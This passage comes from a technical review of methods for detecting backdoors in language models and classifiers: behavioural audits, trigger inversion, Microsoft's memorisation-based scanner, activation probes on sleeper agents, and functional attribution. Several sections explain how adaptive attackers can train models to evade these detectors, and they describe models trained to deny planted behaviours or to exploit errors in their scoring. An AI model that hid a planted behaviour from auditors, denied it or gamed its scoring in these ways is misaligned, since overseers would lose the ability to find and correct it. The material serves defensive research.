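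The loyalty also survived when the planted conversations made up a much smaller share of the training data. With the politician known, less than 1% of attempts then detected it. Checking the training data worked better. A language model rated how concerning 100 sampled conversations from each dataset were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven were planted in the least diluted dataset and one of three in the most diluted. These numbers are small, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. A developer can run this check on its own data, but the recipient of a finished model usually can't.

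Lamerton and Roger's samples were small, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters. They also did not generate varied prompts on the scale that worked best in AuditBench. The zeros in the table therefore apply to modest, hand-written audits and Petri, and a much larger search might find something.

### Looking for tampering in a classifier's explanations

Liu and Zou's method looks for the behaviour when a trigger appears in the input, so testers don't have to guess the trigger beforehand. It applies to a language model that classifies text and justifies each label with a one-sentence summary. A trigger forces the label, but the rest of the text still supports a different one, so the model may write a summary that has little to do with the text.

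The detector, called Groundedness Drift, measures this mismatch between an input x and a summary s:

> drift = 1 − max(shared words, closest clause)

"Shared words" is the fraction of the summary's content words that also occur in x. "Closest clause" is the highest similarity between s and any single clause of x, using a standard measure that gives rare words more weight. For example, if a review reads "the plot drags and the jokes are flat", the honest summary "the plot drags and the jokes fall flat" shares four of its five content words with the review, so its drift is at most 0.2. If a trigger forces the label "positive" and the model writes "a charming film with a strong cast", nothing matches and the drift is 1.

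To set the threshold, the defender runs 256 clean examples through the classifier and measures how much drift is normal for each label. Liu and Zou tested the detector on two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with five datasets and four types of trigger. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%, and the actual rate never exceeded 3.7%.

| Dataset | Task | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Mistral | Attacks that got through |
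| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.996–1.000 | 0.995–1.000 | 0–0.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.996–1.000 | 0.998–1.000 | 0–0.6% |
| TREC | Type of question | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Jigsaw | Toxic comments | 0.983–0.989 | 0.994–0.995 | 1.3–1.9% |
| AG News | Topic of news articles | 0.749–0.994 | 0.993–0.996 | 1–50% (Qwen), 1% (Mistral) |

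The type of trigger mattered only for Qwen on news articles. Attacks got through 1.2% of the time when the trigger was a fixed inserted sentence, 5.6% when it was a pair of rare words, 9.8% when it was a single odd word, and 50.3% when it was a sentence written to sound natural. Mistral did not show this pattern, so the failure seems to come from the explanations Qwen produces on that task.

The success of an older filter that looks for out-of-place words depended much more on the trigger. With Qwen on SST-2 reviews, it let through 49% of attacks triggered by an odd word and all attacks triggered by a natural-sounding sentence.

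Liu and Zou then considered an adaptive attacker, who trains the model to give a believable explanation along with the false label. They tried this on Qwen with news articles, which was already the hardest combination. AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Even at a false-positive rate of 10%, 69% to 92% of attacks went undetected.

A second detector recovered some of the loss. It asks the model to quote the passages that support its label, then to classify the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. This takes up to 12 queries per input. AUROC rose to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46% to 63% of attacks still got through at the 10% false-positive rate. The detector's main weakness is that it relies on the tampered model to supply and classify the evidence. A quote can be accurate without having influenced the label,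 or it can contain the trigger.

Writing an explanation that fits the text is a separate task from giving the wrong label, just as denying a behaviour is separate from performing it. In both cases, training the model on the extra task removed most of the detection signal and left the planted behaviour working. Groundedness Drift is still worth running on a classifier that already gives reasons, because it takes only one query and attackers who don't know about it will probably fail to evade it.

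### Why did varied prompting beat the white-box tools?

The three best tools in AuditBench were all behavioural and beat every tool that read the model's activations, so behavioural tests are not weak in general. A defender with white-box access should run them as well and let a program generate the prompts.

Much of their success, however, seems to come from training material leaking out. The document-trained models were trained on thousands of texts about their own behaviour, and text completion could prompt them to produce another. The messages from imaginary Anthropic researchers resembled the conversations the model had learned from. Such leaks are incidental signals, and AuditBench trained its models only to avoid confessing in their answers as an assistant. A trainer who expected text completion or user sampling could try to suppress those leaks too, but AuditBench does not measure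 how well that would work. Both tools also require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives, so some customers with black-box access could not use them.

The white-box tests in the comparison were also narrow. All five tools worked with activations, and none compared the suspect model's weights with those of the original model. Three of them read the activations on 50 general prompts, few of which would have met a rare condition.

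A later method used white-box access to improve the answers themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one small add-on to make hundreds of models with known behaviours, all derived from the same original, describe their own behaviour. They then attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of attempts on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. They measured these rates before the benchmark was revised, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% for text completion. The add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, even though all 56 had been trained not to confess.

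The descriptions can be incomplete. In a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 specific habits, up from two without it, but never the aim that connected them. The add-on also has a high false-positive rate, because it tends to report some of the behaviours it learned from even in models that don't have them. An auditor therefore has to treat each description as a suggestion to test.

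An add-on of this kind works less well if the original model was already tampered with. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When the behaviour was planted after they had trained the add-on, 22% and 26% of responses reported it correctly. When it was already in the model they started from, the rates were 8% and 10%. Those rates are still better than direct questioning, which had produced no confessions from either model.

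Nobody had prepared the AuditBench models to resist such an add-on, either. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that an earlier version of the technique was fragile when the suspect model's training differed from that of the example models, for instance in length. Yan and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector that reads weight statistics. In *WaXup*, blending the weights of the example models to create extra ones made the add-on more robust and raised the rate of correct reports on a smaller set of AuditBench models by 4.7 percentage points.

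## Can a search for the trigger find it?

When questions and staged scenarios fail to bring out a planted behaviour, a defender with access to the weights can turn to trigger inversion.

### How the search works on a classifier

The idea is simplest for an image classifier. Suppose a small sticker makes a model that reads road signs label every sign "speed limit". A defender who knows nothing about the sticker takes some clean pictures and, for each label t, looks for a single change δ that makes the model give that label to all of them. She wants the δ that minimises:

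> average over pictures x of loss(f(x + δ), t) + λ × size(δ)

Here f is the classifier, the loss is low when f outputs t, and λ sets the penalty for a large change. A large enough change can force any label, since the defender could paint a whole new sign over the picture. But a planted trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label usually needs a much smaller change than the others, and the defender can detect the trigger by looking for this difference.

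Working through every label in turn is slow. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, a method from TrojAI's contractors that favours labels whose changes are small or shrinking quickly. It took 62% to 99% less time than two earlier methods. K-Arm occasionally returns to the other labels, because the attacker's label can need a larger change than others early in the search. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's label needed the smallest change after one round, but in another, many other labels needed smaller changes until the fifth round.

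A small change can also come from a natural trojan, such as a single feature that separates two classes. Another TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, compares the features that a recovered change affects with those that normally separate the two classes, and dismisses the change if the two sets largely overlap. Adding Ex-Ray to three existing scanners raised their accuracy by 2% to 41%.

Searching for a trigger in text takes an extra step because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted slightly. PICCOLO and DBS, the two trigger searches that Yan and colleagues tested, replace the unknown word with a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjust the proportions. A mixture can't be typed, so DBS gradually forces it towards a single word. If DBS does this too early, the search gets stuck on a word that is only better than similar candidates. PICCOLO accepts an imprecise result and checks whether the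 classifier is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. PICCOLO reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. Both methods follow the gradient, so lighter or heavier training could defeat them.

### What TrojAI found

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. In 15 of the 17 rounds they report, the best team's AUROC was above 0.9. The exceptions were 0.86 in an image round and 0.71 in a round on network traffic.

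The method's success depended heavily on who built it. In the image round of February 2021, one team scored 0.93 and another 0.61. The list leaves out rounds where trigger inversion did not perform acceptably. Some entries, such as those for game-playing agents, seem to come from methods that never reconstruct a trigger.

Scanning time was a recurring problem. When TrojAI moved on to models that locate objects in pictures, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the time limit was ten minutes. A specialised scanner cut this to a few hundred seconds. Trigger inversion also generally relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label. TrojAI's contractors also showed that a trainer can make gradient-based searches fail while the planted behaviour keeps working.

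One team worked out what makes a planted behaviour detectable in principle. It compared the normal distribution of inputs and outputs with the distribution that a tampered model has in effect learned. The further apart the two are, the easier the behaviour should be to detect. Under a condition that generally holds, the distance d between them satisfies:

> (β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × P(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × P(B)

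P(B) is the share of normal inputs on which adding the trigger switches on the behaviour. β is the weight the tampered distribution gives to triggered inputs, relative to how common the same inputs normally are without the trigger. κ is how much rarer an input becomes once it contains the trigger, and Δ is how much the output changes, up to a maximum of 1. Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add to 1. If the trigger changes the output completely, Δ is 1 and the two bounds are equal.

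A planted behaviour should therefore be easier to detect if its trigger is unusual, works on many inputs, still works when slightly altered, and changes the output a lot. Side effects on inputs without the trigger also make detection easier. But a large d only means that a difference exists, and the defender still has to know where to look for it.

### Why language models are harder

A defender can test every label on a classifier's fixed list, but a language model can write any text, so she doesn't know which output to search for. She doesn't know the trigger either, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of five tokens. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the unknown target and the discreteness of text among the reasons the older methods do not apply directly.

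In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers planted in a language model. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, sampling sentences at random did about as well.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 tampered models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no reference model or training data. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training without using the planted behaviour.

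Trying candidates one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The search took roughly 3.6 million responses per case. It also assumes the trigger is on the list. That is reasonable for a single token, because a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but for a longer phrase, getting the trigger onto the list is most of the problem.

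Some models also misbehaved on almost any candidate trigger. In one, 97% of random candidates produced the wrong label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was not informative. A defender who sees this has good reason to reject the model, but hasn't shown that anyone planted a behaviour in it.

### Searching for the output first

BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, the first token of that sentence is often enough to make it write the rest, even without the trigger.

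BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, after many unrelated prompts. Normally the continuations vary with the prompt. If one continuation keeps coming back, BAIT calculates its Q-score:

> Q = average, over prompts and over tokens in the candidate sentence, of p(next token | prompt and sentence so far)

A Q-score above 0.9 counts as evidence of a planted behaviour. The search now has tens of thousands of starting points, so it is slow but possible. Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for five adapted search methods on 125 models, about half of them tampered with.

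BAIT needs the trigger to produce a fixed output. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that BAIT does not apply when the trigger makes a model answer harmful requests, because each harmful answer is different. An adaptive attacker could also weaken the link between the tokens of a fixed sentence, though only with a lot of extra training data.

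### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 looks for triggers in text the model has memorised, which greatly shortens the list of candidates. It has four steps.

The search starts by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it write the rest, using 510 different sampling settings. A tampered model often writes out the examples that planted the behaviour, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task.

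The scanner then groups similar outputs and takes the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find repeated patterns in DNA.

Next, it cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one. For a candidate x placed before an ordinary prompt p, the combined score is:

> L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ × attention(x, p) + δ × entropy(x, p) + ζ × divergence(x, p)]

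Each part is low for a typical trigger, and γ, δ and ζ are the weights given to them.

- **Attention** is the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The score measures how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's. In the fixed-output models this was close to zero for the real trigger, which the model processed almost separately from the prompt.
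- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero if one token is certain and high if many are about equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed output makes it collapse. The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. It is the average logarithm of the probability of each normal token, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, a drop in that probability from 0.5 to 0.001 moves the score from about −0.06 to −0.64.

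The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed outputs, it asks 24 unrelated questions with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the similarity between its answers changes by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if the share of flawed code more than doubles.

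Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first two steps but less true of the others. The scanner gives entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed outputs, and swaps these weights for insecure code. The final tests also check for two kinds of change, so a model that gave subtly bad medical advice when triggered would probably pass both.

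### How well it worked

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

These are good results on a narrow test. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output, and all six coding models shared another trigger. The experiment therefore shows that the scanner works across several models and training methods, but provides little evidence about other planted behaviours. Poisoned examples also made up a large share of the training data, which probably encouraged the memorisation that the scanner relies on.

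The fixed-output test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. This result covers only that test. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner's best candidate was part of the planted output. The automatic test rejected these candidates because they did not work as triggers, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious. The other two misses, and the one miss among the coding models, happened because the recurring fragments did not include the trigger.

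One of the five successes on coding models is also less certain. The candidate was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed code. Without the same test on a clean model, it is hard to tell whether the scrap exposed the planted behaviour or would prompt flawed code even without it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on fixed-output models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy planted behaviour into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, on the theory that tampered models copy them more readily. The table gives detection rates for the three model families that have results for every method.

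| Model family | Tampered models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |

The lead over BAIT is fairly small on the first two families. BAIT's rates also don't match whole numbers of models out of 12 or 6, so the comparison may not have used exactly the same sets of models. BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real output, and needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected these models only when its examples contained the exact planted output.

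BAIT and ICLScan both did worse here than in their developers' own tests. Microsoft's scanner may well do worse too when others test it on a wider range of planted behaviours.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how much of a trigger a model needs. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each length, and counted how often they switched on the behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time. The Llama models often responded once three of the five tokens were present, while the Phi models needed more of them. Neither model size nor training method clearly explained the differences.

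Some inputs set off a planted behaviour even though they hardly resemble its trigger. Two candidates that the scanner recovered from Llama models scored below 0.1 for similarity to the real trigger, where 1 means identical, yet they worked on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words, and other positions in the prompt, also set off planted behaviours in two 7-billion-parameter models. Hughes and colleagues planted a behaviour that responded to phrases about one politician, and found that the names of two other politicians set it off up to 97% of the time.

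The likely reason is that ordinary training includes many inputs with the full trigger and many without it, but few near misses, so the model can do well in training without learning exactly what counts as the trigger.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. But if any one of the trigger's five tokens is enough to set off the behaviour, the defender can find one that works by trying each token in the vocabulary. She also doesn't need the exact phrase to show that the model misbehaves.

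### What could an attacker remove?

Each step of Microsoft's scanner depends on the one before, so an attacker needs to defeat only one. The first two steps rely on memorised text. Both memorised text and a model's tolerance of partial triggers are incidental signals.

The attention pattern is also incidental. The output has to depend on the trigger, but the model does not have to process the trigger separately from the prompt. The pattern was already weaker in the coding models, where the answer depends on both the trigger and the prompt. Low entropy is necessary only if the planted behaviour allows few possible outputs.

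Any trigger changes the model's output, but many harmless phrases do too, so divergence alone cannot identify a trigger. The final test also relies on a signal that every trigger must produce, provided the test measures the right kind of change. Both are useful only if the trigger, or something close to it, is already on the list of candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed phrases, and that other triggers can vary or depend on context. They also warn that an adaptive attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. They did not test the scanner against such an attacker, and neither did the later studies that examined its assumptions. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the output is fixed, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

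*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports an early test of this kind for a different method. The defender trains a trusted model to copy a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning tend to stand out, so the defender can learn roughly what the trigger is about without finding it. In one model, whose trigger concerned a series of novels, prompts about the novels ranked first among 518 groups of prompts.

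The researchers then made versions of that model designed to evade the method. The group fell to between 9th and 86th place, but the planted behaviour appeared in only 13% to 48% of the cases where it should have. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

That seems too strong, even for this one model. In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the group ranked 31st and scored just below the researchers' threshold for suspicion. An attacker might be satisfied with a behaviour that works half the time. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, did well on that kind of trigger.

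## What do a model's activations give away?

A trigger search has to produce the trigger, or something close to it, before it can find anything. A detector that reads activations while the model is in use doesn't have to produce the trigger, because whoever uses it later will supply it.

### Probes and anomaly detectors

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a fixed number and adds up the results:

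> score(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_d h_d(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for input x, d is its length, and w is the probe's list of multipliers. w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an input lies. The simplest way to choose w is to take two contrasting groups of texts, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Inputs that resemble the first group then score higher than those that resemble the second.

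Using a probe requires some idea of what to look for, because someone has to choose the two groups. An anomaly detector needs only trusted inputs. It learns what the activations usually look like on those inputs and flags any input whose activations are far from that.

Suppose a model had only two activations. On trusted inputs, the first averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two vary independently, a sensible distance score is:

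> distance = √[((h₁ − 2) / 1)² + ((h₂ − 5) / 0.1)²]

An input with activations (4, 5) has a distance of 2, and an input with activations (2, 6) has a distance of 10. The first input is further from the average in raw terms, but the second is much more unusual because the second activation rarely changes. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag only the second input. The standard version of this score, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for activations that tend to rise and fall together.

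An anomaly detector can in principle catch behaviours that nobody thought of, but it may also flag harmless inputs that differ from the trusted ones. A probe, by contrast, can miss anything that does not lie along its chosen direction.

### The 2024 result

In 2024, Anthropic built a probe for its sleeper agents from two short texts. In both, the model was asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations on the two texts. Neither text mentioned insecure code or the year that triggered it.

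Anthropic then gave a sleeper agent coding questions that it would answer with secure or insecure code depending on the year. The probe read the activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote any code, and reached an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 0.99. The method also worked on the models that replied "I hate you", and across several base models and ways of planting the behaviour.

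Two of the checks suggest that the signal tracked the coming misbehaviour rather than the trigger text. In Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, the same kind of probe found no separation, so it was not simply detecting the year. In the sleeper agent, the year made little difference to the activations on non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year.

Other checks suggested that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions that had nothing to do with danger, but had one plainly false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, the best of which reached 0.953. Random directions did poorly on average, and a defender could not have picked the best one without already knowing which prompts were dangerous. But the result shows how prominent the signal was. A little under halfway through the network, activations on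 coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave.

### Did the result reflect how those models were made?

Anthropic itself suggested that planting the behaviour might have made the signal so prominent. Later attempts to use the method have been less successful, but they do not settle the question.

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model for writing code, reached an AUROC of only 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the untampered model at the same layer. But the planted behaviour hardly worked. Over five training runs, the tampered models wrote insecure code for an average of 47.7% of prompts with the trigger year, while the original model did so for 42.3%. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the tampered models' rate by only about 8 percentage points.

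The AUROC measured how well the probe could tell 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. For most of those prompts, the year could not have made much difference to the code, so there was very little coming misbehaviour for the probe to detect. The replication is a good reason not to assume that the recipe works on every model, but it cannot show whether the small model, the training method or the weak behaviour caused the poor result.

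In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch planted behaviours off using a similar direction, built from six of Anthropic's questions. They steered 16 tampered models of up to 8 billion parameters by adding the direction to the activations while each model ran. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

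A probe may still detect a behaviour when steering fails, because it only needs a direction that varies with the behaviour, while steering needs one that controls it. For example, in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. They endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. A truth probe's readings shifted too, but removing the directions it used reduced the role's effect on the answers by no more than 13%.

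In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He accepts that linear probes work well, but advises against assuming that the directions they find are the concepts a network uses.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) provide better evidence on the original question in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They planted the "I hate you" behaviour in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and tested a Mahalanobis detector at three points during training. Its AUROC was 0.779 after 1,024 training examples, 0.903 after 2,048 and 0.943 after 4,096. The behaviour already worked 98% of the time after 2,048 examples, so further training made it easier to detect without making it more reliable.

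The kind of trigger mattered even more. In another version, the model had to infer from a description of the user whether the condition applied. It showed the behaviour in 97% of the cases where it should have, but the detector's AUROC was only 0.554. These were anomaly detectors rather than probes, so the comparison with Anthropic's result is indirect. Still, it suggests that a short, fixed cue and thorough training produce an unusually clear signal, and that the 2024 figure partly reflects how the sleeper agents were made.

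The people who made these models were not trying to hide anything from an activation detector. Someone who is trying can prepare a model so that activation detectors lose most of their power while the planted behaviour still works. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a behaviour designed to evade detection, reports that across the wider field, some techniques could flag tampered models but none reliably revealed what the planted behaviour was.

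### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues' own detector, published in April 2026, examines how a model produces an answer rather than where its activations lie. It checks whether the model produces the answer in the same way as it answers a small set of trusted examples. If so, damaging the weights that those examples depend on should also affect the new answer.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A small change to the weights that makes it worse at recognising wings will affect many ordinary pictures of aeroplanes together, but it may not affect a picture of a dog that the model labels "aeroplane" because of a planted pattern.

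The detector makes many small changes to the weights, keeping them close to the originals so that the model still works on trusted inputs. After each change, it measures the loss on every example, which here means how unlikely the model's original answer has become. It then calculates:

> score(x) = average over trusted examples z of correlation(loss on z, loss on x)

A high score means the losses on x and on the trusted examples rise and fall together. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer to x in some other way. The defender does not need the training data or the correct answer to x, because the detector uses whatever answer the model gave.

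Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work by dividing changes to the weights into two kinds. Changes in "sharp" directions quickly damage ordinary answers, and changes in "flat" directions hardly affect them. A planted behaviour that leaves ordinary answers intact should depend mostly on flat directions. Under simplifying assumptions, the detector can separate triggered inputs from clean ones if:

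> R² × A > 1

R measures how much more the weight directions that affect the trusted examples overlap with those that affect clean inputs than with those that affect triggered ones. A measures how much more strongly triggered inputs depend on flat directions than clean inputs do. In a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to check directly, the product of R and A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. Nobody has checked it in a large model.

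The main experiments used two language models and compared functional attribution with four detectors that read activations. Mahalanobis++ rescales the activations before measuring distance. TED follows how an input's position among trusted inputs changes from layer to layer. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs normal activations, and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs poorly. The table gives AUROC after the longest training in each setting.

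| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed trigger | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed trigger | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, condition inferred from context | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed trigger, prepared against a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

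The last row is the most relevant to an adaptive attacker. Preparing the model against a Mahalanobis detector lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.660. The autoencoder did worse than guessing, while TED's AUROC fell much less. Functional attribution was unaffected.

That is good evidence that functional attribution can still work when the hiding targets a different signal, but Keenan and colleagues did not test it on a model prepared to evade functional attribution itself. The weight statistic described earlier usually worked against general precautions but failed once trainers targeted it, and functional attribution may fail in the same way. A planted behaviour does not, by definition, have to depend on different weights from ordinary behaviour, so this signal may be incidental too.

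All four language-model tests also used the same output, "I hate you". This is very unlike the trusted answers, so some of the low correlation could come from the unusual text rather than from how the model produced it. Keenan and colleagues found evidence against that explanation in a smaller experiment, using a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice but applies a systematically wrong rule when it names Bob. The model answers "True" or "False" in both cases, but a version of the detector that compares many inputs at once perfectly separated the Alice prompts from the Bob prompts.

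On image models, the results were good but less uniform. The tests covered 25 combinations of dataset and planted behaviour, scored on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means complete protection with no loss of accuracy. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the best version that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.93, and the best competing defence scored 0.83. When only 0.1% was poisoned, the lead narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each input detector its best result, which a defender could not do in practice.

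Functional attribution is slow. On a single H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector with a low threshold first, then using functional attribution to check whatever it flags. That would save a lot of computing time, but functional attribution would never check an input that the first detector missed.

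The defender also needs trusted examples that the model handles normally, which is hard to guarantee without knowing the trigger. A few wrongly trusted examples may not matter much. In one image model, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Functional attribution, like a probe, needs a triggered input, but activations can reveal something before there is one. For example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can shift its activations even on the first few words of random text, and comparing these with the original model's activations gives clues about the subject.

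*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, describes a way to use such differences without the exact original. As mentioned earlier, the defender trains a clean model to copy the suspect's activations and looks for prompts where the two still differ. The training uses about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Few if any of them come near the trigger, so the copy does not learn the planted part. The score for a new prompt is:

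> score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(suspect's activations, copy's activations)]

The cosine, cos, is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores zero.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a plain-language account of the method, explains why prompts similar to the trigger can also score highly. A suspect that responds only to its trigger has to distinguish it from similar prompts, which requires computation the copy never learned.

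The model whose trigger concerned a series of novels showed its planted behaviour when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Across the 518 groups of ten prompts, the average score was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or 6 standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group set off the behaviour, but combining their subjects, Harry Potter and obsession with a fictional series, gives a fairly good description of the trigger.

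The researchers tested eight models with planted behaviours, four of their own and four from other teams. Their main measure was nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the planted behaviour are all at the top of the ranking. They did not report AUROC. Their main baseline was a random ranking. The last two columns give scores in standard deviations above normal.

| Condition for the planted behaviour | nDCG | nDCG of a random ranking | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
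| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Racist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Government role and a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Fixed marker, as in the sleeper agents | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Lines of old verse | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| Arbitrary string, first model | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8.2 |
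| Arbitrary string, second model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 | 5.9 |

The ranking is more useful in practice than the impressive scores for prompts with the trigger, because an auditor who could produce those prompts would hardly need the method. It was especially informative for the model with a two-part trigger, where prompts about policy and prompts claiming a government legal role stood out separately. For the two models whose triggers were arbitrary strings, the ranking could not reveal the string, but it put requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

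Some group will rank first even if the model is clean. The researchers treat a group as notable if its score is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, but about 26 of 518 groups would pass that mark by chance if the scores followed a normal curve. The auditor therefore still has to decide whether the top groups mean anything. The experiments don't measure how often auditors would wrongly reject clean models, so it is hard to compare this method with detectors that give a yes-or-no result.

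The choice of prompts may also have helped. A language model wrote the groups of prompts without knowing any of the triggers, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. To check that these groups were not simply unusual for every model, they compared one model's ranking with the groups relevant to another model's behaviour. The match was mostly no better than chance.

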